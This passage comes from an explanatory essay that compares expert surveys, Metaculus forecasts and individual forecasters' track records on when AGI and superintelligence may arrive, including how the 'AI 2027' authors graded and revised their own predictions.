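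The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and in which year this would happen if it did. It didn't ask directly when AGI would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

The dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Including it, the chance that the panel will agree is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

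Forecasts of what a panel will say are easy to misreport. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, pointed out that the institute had presented answers to an earlier question as probabilities. The institute changed its report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will describe the AI of 2030 as closest to a "rapid" scenario. This differs from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert could expect about a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happens.

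### Why the dates differ

The Forecasting Research Institute's date for AGI is eight years later than AI Impacts', even though its answers are about 16 months newer and its definition of AGI doesn't require physical work, both of which would suggest an earlier date. Some of the difference may arise because the Institute's definition requires half of a panel to be convinced that AGI exists, and people can go on denying it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that changing the wording of a survey question substantially changes the results.

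The date also depends on who answers the survey. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it used. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff. A survey with more company staff would therefore probably give earlier dates. Those dates might be more accurate, since company staff see unreleased models, but people who expect superintelligence soon are also more likely to want a job at a company trying to build it.

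A survey's forecast can shift because it sampled different people, even if no expert changed their mind. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the surveyed group expanded from two venues to six in 2023, the same year its forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 12 years earlier. The release of ChatGPT between the two rounds is the more obvious explanation, but the figures alone can't separate its effect from that of the new sample. Comparing different surveys is even riskier. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, present a survey they conducted in 2012 and 2013, in which experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and expected superintelligence within 30 years after that. The latest AI Impacts round gives a similar date, 2042, but this is weak evidence that twelve years of deep learning barely changed experts' forecasts.

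The Forecasting Research Institute can avoid this problem by asking the same people again. In 2025 and again in 2026, 264 of its experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, given that the longest time horizon METR had measured grew several times over in the nine months between the surveys.

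Publication delays matter more when AI changes quickly. When respondents answered the AI Impacts survey, the best model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes. By the time the results came out 21 months later, METR had measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

A three-week survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long the best 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the year-end forecast. The same experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. That is less than one and a half doublings from 3.1 hours, so even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027.

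### Surveys about methods

Larson's claim is about methods, so a survey about dates doesn't test it. A March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, came closer to testing it. Twenty-four experienced researchers wrote the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 others answered a survey for it, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Of the respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to van der Weij in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Academics made up 67% of the sample and company researchers 19%.

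This is substantial support for Larson from people who know the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that the report's panel thought current systems couldn't plan far ahead, learn continuously or remember events as people do. But "current approaches" meant something different then, when reasoning models were only months old. A respondent could reasonably have taken the question to be about making language models bigger. If so, she could have correctly answered "very unlikely", and the models that developers later trained with much more reinforcement learning would not have proved her wrong.

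In a much smaller survey from October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had published work on AI about both methods and dates, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods were enough, and 26.2% said they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a breakthrough.

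In the same survey, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Together, these groups make up 68 of the 103 respondents. Since 54 respondents thought AGI needed a breakthrough, at least 19 must have given both answers. These researchers think AGI can come soon even though nobody has the method yet. With a sample this small, each percentage could be off by about ten points even if Cybernews had chosen people at random, so it isn't clear that a majority of researchers agree with Larson.

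### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and change them at any time, so its forecasts have no publication delay. Its newest medians, from the second half of 2026, are 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one. The middle half of the probability for the September 2027 forecast runs from September 2026 to November 2029. Another listing from late July has August 2028 and October 2032, so both medians are best treated as accurate to within a year or two.

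"Weakly general" is a low standard. A single system has to pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, score 90% on Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to play the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. Language models passed some of these tests years ago. The harder question requires a system to pass a long Turing test with expert judges and assemble a model car.

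The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports a median forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than Metaculus's forecast in early 2020. A Metaculus listing from February 2025 gave a later median, October 2027. January 2026 passed with the question still open, and a listing from June 2026 gave a median of June 2028. In February 2025, forecasters also expected superintelligence to follow weakly general AI by 42 months, which implied a date in 2031.

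### Predictions from both sides

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The prediction failed, and critics have quoted it ever since. The table lists it alongside later predictions, including some by sceptics.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Wrong |
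| Good, 1965 | Probably an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, not before 2005 or after 2030 | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open; models have passed short versions |
| Larson, 2021 | Machine learning is "perpetually stuck" on narrow applications | No date | Wrong; he now speaks of "Wide AI" |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | A year-by-year scenario of AI progress | 2026 | Mostly right about the technology |
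| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | No date | Wrong about AI progress, partly right about bigger models alone |
| Marcus, May 2022 | AI will fail at most of five named tasks | 2029 | Open |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | It happened in July 2025 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | "AI 2027" on events in 2025 | 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace |
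| Cotra, January 2026 | A 50% time horizon of 24 hours | End of 2026 | Too low; about a working week by November |
| AI Futures model, August 2026 | Less than a 4% chance that AI speeds up progress 1.7 times | November 2026 | The forecasters think it happened |

Simon's other famous mistake was to predict in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty. Anyone who concluded from the missed deadline in 1967 that computers would never beat the champion was also wrong.

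Kurzweil's 2029 prediction has unusually clear terms because he made a $20,000 bet on it in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. The judges will interview each candidate for two hours. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that when GPT-4.5 played a persona, people took it for the human 73% of the time after chatting for five minutes. That is encouraging for Kurzweil, but the judges in his bet will have far more time to find a weakness.

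Ray Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing power by around 2023, but he was wrong. In late 2022, a top graphics card for home computers cost about $1,600, and even at the low precision used for AI, $1,000 bought less than a twentieth of the computing power he predicted. Companies got the computing power they needed by spending billions of dollars.

Marcus's prediction of a "wall" is hard to score because he didn't say what would stop improving or by when. GPT-4 came out a year later, and AI has since solved problems that he would hardly have expected a stalled technology to solve. But he was writing about making networks bigger, and results on Chollet's puzzles partly support him, since size alone did little to help models solve them. Two months after predicting the wall, he made a prediction that is much easier to score. He offered to bet that by 2029 AI would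 not manage three of five tasks: following a film, following a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of faultless code from a plain description, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into code that a computer can check. AI looks close to managing the last task and furthest from cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Williams notes that the superforecasters gave the Olympiad result only a 2.3% chance. AI experts in the same tournament gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on politics and economics, where assuming that little will change is often a good strategy, but it was a bad strategy for AI after 2022.

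Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is the forecasters' best result. He anticipated American restrictions on chip exports, training runs that cost over $100 million, and models that reason by writing out their steps. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that the scenario could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Alexander worked with Kokotajlo on "AI 2027", but Williams, who is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, also thinks the scenario held up surprisingly well. One of its errors was to underestimate progress. Kokotajlo expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but a system from Meta was already among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

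Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's main predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The prediction it finds clearly wrong is that open-source models would fade.

### How the authors graded AI 2027

"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, made many predictions that people could check within a year, and its authors checked them in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same takeoff would happen about 32 to 49 months after publication,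 from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the paper estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* arrived at 65% by averaging by category, to keep the seven predictions about computing power, out of 15 in total, from dominating the result. It reports that averaging over individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

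The scenario also predicted that a model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score at that point was about 75%. But the benchmark's faulty tests may have made a score of 85% impossible even for a perfect programmer, so the shortfall is poor evidence that models were improving slowly.

The authors judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, such as agents that impress in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks. They admit that some of these were easy to predict. They overestimated the leading company's advantage over its rivals, predicting a lead of three to nine months when the real lead was two months at most. By August 2026 they had raised their estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%, and in November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

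### Later, then earlier

The same group has published an unusually complete record of its own changes of mind. These are the medians for AGI that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave at different times, mostly from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
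| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the group | Same |

The older entries are approximate because the group reconstructed some of them from forecasts about slightly different events. Newspapers exaggerated the 2025 change by comparing the group's earlier most likely year, 2027, with a newer median.

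Both men moved their forecasts later during 2025, partly because benchmark scores improved more slowly than they had expected. Lifland's median moved two years later that July, after the group corrected its model and METR published the experiment in which AI slowed programmers down. Their forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* shows the same reversal among other forecasters.

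Forecasters shouldn't be faulted for changing direction, since anyone who could predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it. The size of the revisions is more worrying. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave Lifland's median for an Automated Coder as January 2030, with only a 10% chance before June 2027. Three months later, Lifland thought that SAR, which is harder to build, would probably arrive in 2027. If one report can move a forecast that far, the earlier date cannot have rested on much evidence, and the new one could move as far again.

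Under the August model, the speedup that the group inferred from METR's report had less than a 4% chance of occurring. Either the model or the measurement could have been wrong. If METR's evidence were eight times as likely with a real speedup as without one, it should raise the probability of a speedup from 4% to only 25%. Raising it to 90% would require evidence more than 200 times as likely with a speedup as without one. The group decided that its model was wrong, which makes sense only if the group already had little confidence in the 4% estimate.

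Other forecasters had also thought a large acceleration unlikely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. METR's estimate of a doubling at one company doesn't settle whether that will happen, but it makes the lower end of the range look too low.

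Cotra revised her forecasts even faster. In March, seven weeks after publishing her predictions for 2026, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that those about software "already feel much too conservative". She raised her forecast for the year-end time horizon from 24 hours to over 100. The November figure of about 40 hours is well above her first forecast and well below her second, so she may have overcorrected. But METR changed its tasks in the meantime, and she had warned that it might not be able to measure the true horizon by then.

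The "again" in her title refers to a longer history, which includes her influential 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy. A review by Alexander, which a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that she had been nearly right about how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she had assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, while Alexander puts the true figure at 200%, and this error alone was enough to make her forecast years too late. Over ten years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 14 and 200% growth by 59,000.

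### How much a good record is worth

A few correct predictions are weak evidence of skill. Someone who guesses at random on four yes-or-no questions has a 31% chance of getting at least three right. Many people wrote scenarios about AI in 2021, and readers still discuss Kokotajlo's because it turned out well. Luck is therefore a more likely explanation for his success than it would be if readers had picked him in advance.

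Forecasters who agree have not always reached their views independently. In August, Kokotajlo set the growth rate of AI's help with coding partly by deferring to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, and he had also discussed his 2025 dates with Greenblatt. Cotra works at METR, whose measurements most of the group's forecasts use. If AI progress turns out slower than METR's data suggest, those forecasts will probably all be wrong. Sceptics also repeat one another, and Larson's supporters at Mind Matters barely count as a source separate from him.

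A hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. It could have got nearly all of them right by making only easy predictions, such as that the leading company would release another model. Claims with no date are even harder to prove wrong. The claim that current methods will not reach general intelligence can be disproved only if someone uses those methods to build it, and even then its defenders can say that the methods had changed.

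People who doubt that superintelligence is near have been right every year so far. That is some evidence for their view, since Herbert Simon and I. J. Good both predicted dates for such machines and were wrong by decades. But the doubters would have the same record if superintelligence were going to arrive next year, so the record can't rule that out.

The forecasters' best results have a different weakness, because they come from questions with a measurable outcome, such as a medal, a time horizon or a training budget, and most were settled within five years. Skill at predicting those outcomes would carry over to superintelligence if superintelligence arrived through steady improvement on the same kinds of task. But the AI Futures dates also depend on how fast research taste improves and whether better AI research soon leads to AI that is better at law and medicine, and none of the group's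 successful predictions tested either assumption.
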